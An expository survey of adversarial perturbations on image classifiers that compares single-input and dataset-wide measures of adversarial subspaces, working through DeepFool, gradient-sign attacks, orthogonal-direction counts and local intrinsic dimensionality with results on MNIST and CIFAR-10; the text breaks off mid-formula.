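# Adversarial vulnerability around single inputs and across a whole dataset: how adversarial subspaces are measured and compared

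## What is measured around one input and what is measured across a dataset

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each label in a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. A change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can change the label it returns. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, bounded in a stated norm, that makes a classifier give a wrong label.

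Researchers use the term "adversarial subspace" to mean either the many directions in which an attacker could push a single input or the directions that work as attacks on most inputs in a dataset. A finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Budgets, boundaries and attacks

A classifier gives input $x$ the label $f(x)$, and a perturbation $\delta$ fools it when $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists two other definitions, which compare $f(x+\delta)$ with the true label of either $x$ or $x+\delta$. All three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows.

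Most work measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker's budget is the largest norm allowed, and budgets in different norms are hard to compare. For example, images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 0.25 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.25, for an l2 norm of 7.

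The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's two highest class scores are equal. The boundary normal at a point is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. For a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of $g(x) = w^\top x + b$, the boundary is a flat sheet with normal $w$, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the smallest l2 perturbation in closed form:

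$$r_*(x) = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

For a linear classifier $g$ with weight vector $w$, the smallest l2 perturbation that takes $x$ to the decision boundary is along the boundary's normal and has length $|g(x)|/\|w\|_2$. Under an l-infinity budget, the best direction is instead along $\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which changes every pixel by the same magnitude. For a network with a curved boundary, DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the smallest l2 step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The true smallest l2 perturbation meets the network's boundary at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) compares the direction of DeepFool's perturbation with the boundary normal and finds that the two do not generally line up.

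Other attacks fix the budget in advance and climb the loss, the quantity that training drives down and that is high when the network is wrong. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in every pixel, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves the point back inside the allowed set $x+S$ if it has strayed out. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with network parameters $\theta$, correct label $y$, step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the move back,

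$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where the inner maximum is the attack on the current network and the outer minimum adjusts the network to withstand it. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 46%. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so it is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. A naturally trained network is trained only on unmodified data.

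### Directions, subspaces and singular values

Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, so a step along one does not move you along the other. The span of a set of directions is the subspace of all points you can reach by adding multiples of them. Its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to build it.

The dimension of a span doesn't show whether the vectors point mostly in one direction. For example, the unit vectors (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) span a plane, so the dimension is 2, but all three point mostly along the first axis. The singular values of the matrix with these vectors as columns measure this. The largest singular value is found from the direction whose squared dot products with the columns have the largest sum. Here that direction is the first axis, with a sum of 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28, and the singular value is the square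 root of this sum, 1.51. Among directions orthogonal to the first axis, the second axis has the largest sum, 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which gives a singular value of 0.85. The third axis gives 0. The singular value spectrum, the sorted list of these numbers, is therefore 1.51, 0.85, 0, whereas three mutually orthogonal unit vectors would give 1, 1, 1. The squares always add up to the number of unit-length columns, so a large first value leaves less for the rest, and a spectrum that falls quickly means that the columns share directions.

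### Scattered pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits. As evidence, they reported that a network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large always fooled the network they were computed for. To reconcile this with high test accuracy, they suggested that adversarial inputs may be like the fractions among the real numbers, which have total probability zero even though there is one as close as you like to any number. They presented this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

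Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier for telling positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the measured error is zero, yet every input has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. They objected that nobody had explained why a trained network should learn such an odd rule.

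Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which is $196m$ on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels, and if all the weights have size $m$ it typically shifts the score by about $7m$. Many tiny changes that shift the score in the same direction add up to a large one, so this explanation does not require fine structure. The one-step attack built on this idea caused a shallow linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test images and a deeper network to misclassify 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an input steadily along the attack direction, the wrong labels filled one continuous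 stretch.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" draws two conclusions from the near-linearity of neural networks. The first is that adversarial examples around an input fill "broad subspaces", because any sufficiently long step with a positive dot product with the loss gradient produces one. The second is that a perturbation computed for one clean input should work on others, because direction matters more than position. For the first conclusion, it is enough that the network be nearly linear close to each input. The second also requires the gradients at distant inputs to point in similar directions, which near-linearity around each input separately does not guarantee.

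Some results also challenge the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether an image and its adversarial version share a region. It finds that they do not, and that the path towards the adversarial version crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out strict linearity, but it is weaker evidence against a nearly flat boundary, since neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations whose dot product with the gradient was negative, which a simple linear model would not predict. They concluded that the subspace view misses some of the variety of attacks.

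The evidence is against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered, isolated pockets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, already listed being contiguous and many-dimensional among the known properties of adversarial regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the boundary close to test images throughout large, continuous subspaces, which they take to contradict isolation. The claim that adversarial regions are rare still stands. Ma and colleagues also list low probability as a known property, and a region can extend in dozens of directions yet fill a negligible share of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

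### Counting directions and stacking them

Measuring adversarial vulnerability around one input $x$ means searching for as many mutually orthogonal perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$ as possible, each with l2 norm at most $\varepsilon$ and each able to fool the classifier on $x$ by itself. The result is the count $k$, and the span of the $r_i$ is the local adversarial subspace of $x$. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) build the whole set at once around the loss gradient. Paiton and colleagues search for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on, which yields a list of growing distances as well as a count. They also point out that attack software often clips pixels back into the valid range, which changes the directions of the perturbations. When they checked the 2017 method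 on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped directions was still exactly orthogonal.

The dataset-wide measurement keeps a single direction per input and uses many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, take the smallest perturbation $r(x_i)$ for each of $n$ images, scale it to length 1, and form the matrix

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

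Each column of $N$ is a boundary normal if the attack has found the smallest perturbation. If the spectrum of $N$ falls quickly compared with that of a same-sized matrix of random unit vectors, a few singular vectors span most of the normals. When perturbations drawn from that span also fool the classifier on most inputs, the span is a shared adversarial subspace. It is then the natural place to look for a universal perturbation, a single fixed vector that fools the classifier on most inputs. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) applies the same procedure to MNIST with fast gradient sign perturbations as columns. These are attack directions under an l-infinity budget and generally not normals, so their spectrum measures something slightly different.

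### Two classifiers that look alike from every input

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs with 100 dimensions, each at l2 distance 1 from the boundary. The attacker's budget is 2, and a step that just reaches the boundary counts as a success. Classifier A is linear with two classes, so its boundary is a single hyperplane and all its normals lie along one line. Classifier B's boundary is flat within distance 2 of each input, but its orientation near each input is random and unrelated to the others. Such a boundary is possible if the inputs are more than 4 apart, because the balls of radius 2 around them then do not overlap. Each ball can contain a flat piece at any angle, and the pieces can be joined outside the balls.

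Around any input of either classifier there are exactly four orthogonal fooling directions. Choose axes so that the unit normal is (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, …, 0). A step of length 2 along any of the first four axes advances by 1 towards the boundary and reaches it. A fifth direction cannot exist, because each must have a squared dot product of at least ¼ with the normal, and over orthogonal unit directions these squares add up to at most 1. (The span of the four contains harmless directions too: a step along the first axis minus the second runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it.)

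| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal fooling directions within budget 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of random steps of length 2 that succeed | about 1 in 20 million | about 1 in 20 million |
| Rank of the matrix of normals | 1 | 100 |
| Largest singular value | 31.6 | about 4.2 |
| Smallest singular value | 0 | about 2.2 |

The two classifiers agree in the upper rows because a rotation maps the surroundings of any input of A onto those of any input of B. Rotations preserve l2 lengths and angles, so any l2 measurement confined to the budget around one input must be the same for both. This argument fails for an l-infinity budget, since rotating a boundary changes its l-infinity distance from the input. In the lower rows, the squared singular values add up to 1,000 for each classifier, but A has the whole total in one direction, while B spreads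 it almost evenly across 100 directions.

The difference is large for an attacker who wants one vector for every input. If all of A's inputs lie on the same side of the sheet, a single vector of length 2 along the normal fools A on all 1,000. If a vector of length 2 fools B on some input, then after the vector is scaled to length 1, its squared dot product with that input's normal must be at least ¼. Over all the inputs, these squares add up to at most about 17, the square of the largest singular value, so no vector of length 2 fools B on more than about 70 inputs. However, the singular values alone do not determine how many inputs one vector can fool. If half of A's inputs are instead on each side of the sheet, half of the columns change sign and the singular values stay the same, but a single vector can fool A on only 500 inputs.

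Conversely, the matrix of normals doesn't determine the number of orthogonal fooling directions around an input. Halving the distance from every input of A to the boundary raises that number from 4 to 16 but doesn't change the matrix, whose columns all have length 1 at any distance.

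## The local view: many adversarial directions around each input

If adversarial examples fill broad regions, an adversarial image should keep its wrong label when a little noise is added. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this on three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. They then added random noise 100 times to each adversarial image and to its original, at levels from much weaker to much stronger than the adversarial distortion, and counted how often the label stayed the same. Moving the adversarial images completely out of their regions took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion, especially with OverFeat.

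The original images kept their labels under noise more reliably than the adversarial ones, and Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial regions are less well-behaved than correctly classified ones. But a flat boundary would produce the same difference. Their attack looked for the smallest distortion that changes the label, so an adversarial image lies just past the boundary, while its original lies the full length of the distortion away on the other side. Most of the noise also cancels out, as it does in a linear score. On MNIST, noise as long as the distortion typically moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary by only 1/28 of that length. Testing with noise can therefore rule out isolated adversarial points, but it doesn't count the directions that lead from the original image to a wrong label.

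### How one gradient yields many orthogonal attacks

Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions with a method they call the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace. Let $g = \nabla_x J(x,y)$ be the gradient of the loss at input $x$, and suppose that the network gives a wrong label once the loss has risen by some amount $\gamma$. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget $\varepsilon$, a perturbation $r$ raises it by about $g^\top r$. The task is then to find as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible, each with $\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ and $g^\top r \ge \gamma$. Write $r = \varepsilon u$ with $u$ of length 1, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. The condition becomes

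$$\hat g^\top u \ge a, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

(The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would make the number of directions fall as the budget grows.)

The method rests on a lemma. For a unit vector $\hat g$ in $d$ dimensions and $0 < a \le 1$, the largest number of mutually orthogonal unit vectors that each have an inner product of at least $a$ with $\hat g$ is

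$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{a^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right).$$

The proof has two halves. To see that there can't be more, take any $k$ such vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$. The inner products $\hat g^\top u_i$ are the lengths of perpendicular components of $\hat g$, up to sign, so by Pythagoras their squares add up to at most the squared length of $\hat g$, which is 1. Each square is at least $a^2$. Therefore

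$$k a^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\hat g^\top u_i)^2 \le 1,$$

and $k$ is at most $1/a^2$. Since $k$ is a whole number, it is at most $\lfloor 1/a^2 \rfloor$, and a space of $d$ dimensions has no room for more than $d$ orthogonal directions.

To see that this many exist, let $k = \min(\lfloor 1/a^2 \rfloor, d)$ and rotate the coordinate axes so that $\hat g$ has the value $1/\sqrt{k}$ in each of the first $k$ coordinates and 0 in the rest. Such a rotation exists because a vector with these coordinates has length 1. The first $k$ axes are mutually orthogonal, and each has an inner product of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $\hat g$, which is at least $a$ because $k \le 1/a^2$.

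The four fooling directions around each input of classifiers A and B above are the case $a = 1/2$. For $a = 0.2$, the lemma gives $1/0.04 = 25$ directions. Each is about 78 degrees from the gradient, but the 25 unit vectors add up to exactly $5\hat g$, with each contributing equally. Rotating the whole set about $\hat g$ gives another 25 directions that work equally well.

A high count therefore doesn't mean that a network has many independent weaknesses. If retraining made the network insensitive to the single direction $\hat g$, all 25 attacks would fail at once. For a flat boundary at distance $D$, the count provides no information beyond the distance. A step of length $\varepsilon$ reaches the boundary if its direction has an inner product of at least $D/\varepsilon$ with the normal, so the count is $(\varepsilon/D)^2$, rounded down and capped at $d$. Interpreting the count requires knowing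 the budget, because a budget of five times the distance gives 25 directions and a budget of ten times the distance gives 100.

### The counts on MNIST

A real network is only roughly linear, and the rise in loss needed to change the label is unknown in advance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried several values of $\gamma$ for each image. For each value, they used the lemma to build a set of orthogonal vectors, added each vector to the image separately, and ran the network on each result. They kept the set that produced the most wrong labels. The reported counts include only the vectors that made the network mislabel the image.

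With an l2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 directions per image on a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. The most vulnerable images had more than 200. On a convolutional network, the average was 15.18. This budget is large. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, put the l2 norm of a typical MNIST image at about 9.2, so a perturbation of 5 has more than half the norm of the image. Spread evenly over the pixels, it changes each by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

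On a related fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary along the gradient attack. A flat boundary at that distance would give nine adversarial directions, compared with the average of 44.28. But the count depends on the inverse square of the distance, so a few very vulnerable images can raise the average a great deal. For example, an image at distance 0.35 would contribute about 200 directions. The excess over nine could come from such images, or from boundaries that curve towards the image in directions away from the gradient, and the averages alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

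Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions they had found. These fooled the fully connected network in 99% of cases and the convolutional one in 80%, which they took as evidence that the directions span a dense region of adversarial inputs. If the random combinations use only positive weights, the result fits a flat boundary well, because every positive combination of the lemma's vectors, scaled to the full budget, has at least as large an inner product with the gradient as each vector alone. If the weights can be negative, half of all combinations point away from a flat boundary and only about one in six would cross it. A 99% success rate would then require wrong labels in nearly every direction within the span.

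In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a follow-up mainly about defences, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out that adversarial perturbations do not strictly form a subspace, because a subspace contains the zero vector and adding zero to an image does not fool the model. They suggest "cone" instead, with a dimension that varies with the perturbation budget. Researchers still use "subspace" for the span of the adversarial directions, which also includes harmless ones.

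The number of directions found also depends heavily on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues tried two alternatives to the gradient-aligned method on fully connected MNIST networks. One approximated the loss to second order, found the best perturbation, and then looked for the best one orthogonal to it. It found 1.00 direction per image, because the first perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient and nothing orthogonal to it was aligned closely enough with the gradient to fool the network. The other restricted the search to the region around the image in which the network is exactly linear, and found 2.58. The gradient-aligned method found 44.28 because its vectors are all equally aligned with the gradient, whereas a search that takes the best direction first leaves the remaining directions almost orthogonal to the gradient.

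*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extends the method to the l-infinity norm, where the l2 construction doesn't apply. To get four directions, it randomly divides the pixels into four equal groups. The first perturbation follows the sign of the gradient everywhere except in the first group, where it takes the opposite sign. The other three each reverse the sign in a different group. Any two of the four agree on half of the pixels and disagree on the other half, so they are orthogonal. Each perturbation helps the attack on three quarters of the pixels and hurts it on one quarter, which leaves, on average, half the effect of the full attack. With $k$ directions, each keeps $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the full effect, and the paper proves that no set of orthogonal sign patterns can do better.

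The follow-up applied this to Inception v3, a naturally trained ImageNet classifier, on 500 correctly classified photographs, with l-infinity budgets of up to 16 brightness levels out of 256. The search stopped at 100 directions per photograph and found more than 50 for 30% of the photographs, so large counts are not limited to MNIST. But the lemma applies here too. In a set of 100 such perturbations, each moves with the gradient on only 55% of the pixels and against it on the other 45%, so it seems misleading to count them as 100 separate flaws.

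### What clipping does to the counts

The MNIST counts have a second problem, the clipping that Paiton and colleagues object to. When a perturbation pushed a pixel below 0 or above 1, Tramèr and colleagues set that pixel to 0 or 1, so the network received a different perturbation from the one constructed from the lemma.

Clipping pixels to the valid range can make orthogonal perturbations no longer orthogonal. Suppose an image has two black pixels, both with value 0. The perturbations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but the second would make a pixel negative, so clipping turns it into (1, 0), which is only 45 degrees from (1, 1). Allowed perturbations can only brighten a black pixel or darken a white one, so the product of two such perturbations at any black or white pixel is never negative. On an image made only of pure black and pure white, two allowed perturbations are therefore orthogonal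 only if they change entirely different pixels. MNIST comes close to this case, since more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. This is consistent with Paiton and colleagues' finding that no pair of clipped directions was exactly orthogonal. They concluded that the 2017 findings on dimension rest on "ill-defined subspaces".

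This conclusion is right about the numbers, but it doesn't invalidate the whole result. Clipping doesn't affect the lemma, which is pure geometry. The attacks also succeeded within the budget, because the network misclassified the clipped images themselves and clipping never makes a perturbation longer. However, 44.28 and 15.18 can no longer be read as counts of orthogonal directions. The clipped perturbations may still be linearly independent, and so span as many dimensions as before, but even vectors that point in nearly the same direction can be independent. The figures are best understood as the number of different successful attacks that the method generated from one gradient. Clipping should disturb orthogonality less on photographs, where fewer pixels are at the ends of the range.

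Johnson and Rim still use the original reading, citing the 2017 result as showing that adversarial perturbations occupy a subspace with a dimension "on the order of tens at MNIST scale". By the lemma, a larger budget would have given a larger number, so this estimate depends on the budget of 5 as much as on the networks.

Johnson and Rim computed a local subspace for each image without searching for an attack. Their MNIST network uses units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. From the units' states and the network's weights, they computed seven directions in which the network should be especially sensitive around each image. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an l2 budget of a tenth of each image's norm, and it fooled the network on 28.01% of the test images. Removing each perturbation's component within that image's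 seven-dimensional subspace lowered the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the component within a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it only to 25.42%.

About two thirds of the attack's effect therefore depended on seven of the 784 dimensions, and these seven vary from image to image. The seven directions rarely worked as attacks on their own. When Johnson and Rim stepped forwards and backwards along each one, up to three times AutoAttack's distance limit, they fooled the network on only 7.79% of images, against 1.88% for random directions. The lemma also suggests a simpler explanation. If a perturbation works mainly through its component along one gradient, removing any subspace that contains most of that gradient will stop the attack. Ruling this out would require removing the gradient alone and counting how many attacks still succeed, but Johnson and Rim compared their subspace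 with random ones instead.

### A search for the nearest boundary in each new direction

Paiton and colleagues keep the directions orthogonal by making both orthogonality and the pixel range conditions of the search itself, so they have nothing to clip afterwards. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and class scores $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the search for direction number $m$ solves

$$\begin{aligned}
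\text{minimise}\quad & \frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\|\delta_m\|\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x+\delta_m) > f_y(x+\delta_m),\\
& x+\delta_m \in [0,1]^n,\\
& \delta_k^\top \delta_m = 0 \ \text{ for all } k < m .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The first term of the objective favours images with a high loss, and the second favours short perturbations. The weight $\kappa$ balances the two, and a binary search adjusts it during the run. The first condition requires the network to assign any wrong label, the second keeps every pixel in range, and the third makes the new perturbation orthogonal to all earlier ones.

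The procedure is greedy, in that it finds perturbations one at a time and never revises an earlier one to make room for later ones. The length of each perturbation is an estimate of the distance to the boundary when all earlier directions are excluded.

This order of search makes the result far more informative than the 2017 count. With a linear two-class classifier, the first perturbation would follow the boundary normal. Every direction orthogonal to it would run parallel to the boundary, so the search would end after one direction. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries between the correct class and the others, so an exact greedy search would find at most nine directions, as long as the pixel range doesn't interfere. (The second-order search of 2017 stopped at 1.00, much as it would on a linear classifier.) A long greedy list with slowly growing distances cannot come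 from one gradient divided into parts.

Paiton and colleagues ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks they compared had classified correctly. They stopped the search at 50 directions per image, and it reached 50 for every image. The average distance grew smoothly but more and more slowly along the list, with most of the growth in the first few directions. On the naturally trained network, even the perturbations in the fiftieth direction were not visually noticeable. A second, larger naturally trained network gave nearly the same distances.

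The table gives the accuracy Paiton and colleagues report for naturally trained networks when the attacker can perturb the input along only one direction from the list, within the stated l2 budget.

| Dataset and l2 budget | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 (no attack) | 95.25% | 95.25% | 95.25% | 95.25% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 51.43% | 62.86% | 70.48% | 79.06% | 83.82% |
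| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.91% | 4.76% | 5.72% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0 (no attack) | 98.59% | 98.59% | 98.59% | 98.59% | 98.59% |
| MNIST, 2 | 1.77% | 18.34% | 47.91% | 83.54% | 93.55% |
| MNIST, 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.05% | 32.74% |

Each column describes a single direction, not an attack that can combine all the directions up to that number. Accuracy mostly rises from left to right in the table. If each column allowed such combinations, accuracy would fall, because having more directions could only help the attacker.

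The CIFAR-10 percentages look more precise than they are. Each equals the network's accuracy on the full test set, 95.25%, multiplied by the share of the 100 images that the network still classifies correctly. At a budget of 0.25, the 1.91% along the first direction means that two images were still classified correctly, and the 10.48% along the tenth means that eleven were. With 100 images, a count of eleven is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 19%. This imprecision doesn't change the main result, which is that each of the first ten directions by itself fools the network on at least 89 of the 100 images at a budget of 0.25, and on all of them at 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by little more than one brightness level out of 255.

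These figures also test whether one flat boundary could be responsible. At a budget of 0.1, 54 of the 100 images still have the correct label along the first direction, so the nearest boundary the search found for them is more than 0.1 away. At a budget of 0.25, 89 images have the wrong label along the tenth direction. At least 43 images are in both groups. By the lemma, a flat boundary more than 0.1 away allows at most six orthogonal crossings within 0.25, because $(0.25/0.1)^2 = 6.25$. If the directions are in order of distance, these 43 images have ten. A flat boundary could still explain these results only if the search missed a much nearer crossing on all 43 images, which is implausible because a flat boundary is the easiest kind to search.

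For many of these images, therefore, either the boundary must bend around the image or the boundaries with several other classes must surround it on different sides. Flat boundaries with the nine other classes would account for at most nine directions out of 50, so they can't explain the longer lists. Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature and found that it bends both ways at every point they examined. This is the best evidence that a typical image has a large adversarial region of its own, with many directions that do not reduce to one gradient.

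### Between the directions

The boundary might come close to the image along each of the 50 axes but be far away in every other direction. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each image's subspace and repeated this as they added axes one by one. Each random direction was a sum of the axes with weights drawn from a normal distribution, a standard way to cover all directions evenly. They located the boundary along each direction by binary search, starting with a near point that had the correct label and a far point that had a wrong one, then testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the interval.

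The distance to the boundary in directions between the axes also grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions. For each subspace, Paiton and colleagues divided the largest distance in any sampled direction by the largest distance along an axis. The ratio was usually low, so the boundary stays about as close between the axes as on them. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the axes. The number of samples seems sufficient. For one image's 50-dimensional subspace, they drew 100 directions ten times, and the average distance was 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

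A more serious problem is that many of the sampled directions reach the boundary only where some pixel is below 0 or above 1, which is impossible in a real image. Paiton and colleagues excluded these directions. They say that at least 40% of the sampled directions remained for the naturally trained network, so they may have excluded up to 60% in some subspaces. The excluded directions are probably not a random sample, because a pixel is more likely to leave its range when the boundary is further away. The distances they report are therefore probably shorter than the true average.

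The signs of the weights give another reason to expect many random directions to miss the boundary. Normally distributed weights are negative as often as positive, and a step opposite to $\delta_1$ may not fool the network even though a step along $\delta_1$ does. If the boundary lay on only one side of the image, about half of the random directions would point away from it. Finding the boundary within range in 40% of directions is compatible with an adversarial region that is near the image on some sides but not others. It is safer to say that the boundary is close in a large part of the 50-dimensional subspace than that it is close throughout.

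### The weaker result on MNIST

On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues used 500 test images and found a much smaller adversarial region than on CIFAR-10. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions at any distance. The boundary also gets farther away much faster from one direction to the next. A fair comparison uses the budget at which the first direction leaves an accuracy of just under 2%, which is 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on MNIST. At these budgets, the tenth direction leaves an accuracy of 10.48% on CIFAR-10 and 93.55% on MNIST. By the third direction, the MNIST network already classifies almost half of the digits correctly.

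The later MNIST columns may even overstate the attack's success. Up to the fourth direction, the accuracies correspond to whole numbers of images out of 500, but from the fifth on they do not. The most likely reason is that images are dropped once the search finds no further direction for them. The later columns would then describe only the images for which the search found more directions.

Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to MNIST's pixels, most of which are already at the edge of their range. Allowed perturbations can change a black or white pixel in only one direction, so orthogonal ones must largely use different pixels. The first perturbation uses the most effective pixels, which leaves less effective ones for each later perturbation. The pixel range also limits the sampled directions. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the naturally trained MNIST network, the boundary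 was outside the allowed range in 90% of cases. The short lists of adversarial directions therefore reflect the data format as well as the network, which makes MNIST poorly suited to counting these directions, although it was the first dataset researchers used to do so.

The count of "fewer than 30" and the 2017 count of 44.28 come from different networks and different search methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that clipping inflated the earlier count. The searches would produce a gap even without clipping, because the gradient-aligned method divides one gradient evenly to get as many successes as it can within a fixed budget, while the greedy search uses the best direction first.

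For the same reason, a greedy list contains fewer orthogonal attacks than can fit within a given budget. On a flat boundary, it would contain one direction where the lemma allows 25. The solver also doesn't guarantee the shortest perturbation, so the boundary may be closer along each axis than the reported distance. Both errors make the region look smaller than it is. The list stops at 50 directions because computing time was limited, and nothing indicates that the region ends there.

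The CIFAR-10 results cover only 100 images and one training run per network. Paiton and colleagues justify the single run by noting that five MNIST runs with different random starting points gave similar distances. They also computed each image's list separately, so the distances do not show whether different images share directions, as was also the case with classifiers A and B.

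## Other local measures: intrinsic dimension and the share of perturbations that succeed

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes the region around an input by how other data points are spread there, rather than by how many orthogonal directions lead out of the input's class. Some researchers have proposed using LID to identify adversarial inputs.

### How neighbour distances give a dimension

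Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of the input $x$. If the data fill an $m$-dimensional sheet evenly around $x$, then $F(r)$ grows like $r^m$, and doubling the radius takes in $2^m$ times as many points. LID recovers the exponent from the rate of growth:

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

For $F(r) = c\,r^m$, the derivative is $c\,m\,r^{m-1}$, so the formula gives $m$ at every distance. The LID of $x$ is the limit of the formula's value as $r$ shrinks to zero, and it need not be a whole number.

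In practice $F$ is unknown. Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The natural logarithms of the ratios of each distance to the largest are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of that, 1.7. Neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 have the same average distance, but the estimate is 8.5. Nearly equal distances suggest a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on the ratios.

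### What a high dimension does to a nearest-neighbour classifier

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. To attack it, pick a training example from another class and move the input straight towards it until that example is the closest. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a technical report that became a conference paper in 2017, proved how far the input has to move. If the target is the input's $k$-th nearest neighbour in expectation, it becomes the nearest in expectation once the input has covered slightly more than the fraction

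$$1 - (2k)^{-2/\mathrm{LID}}$$

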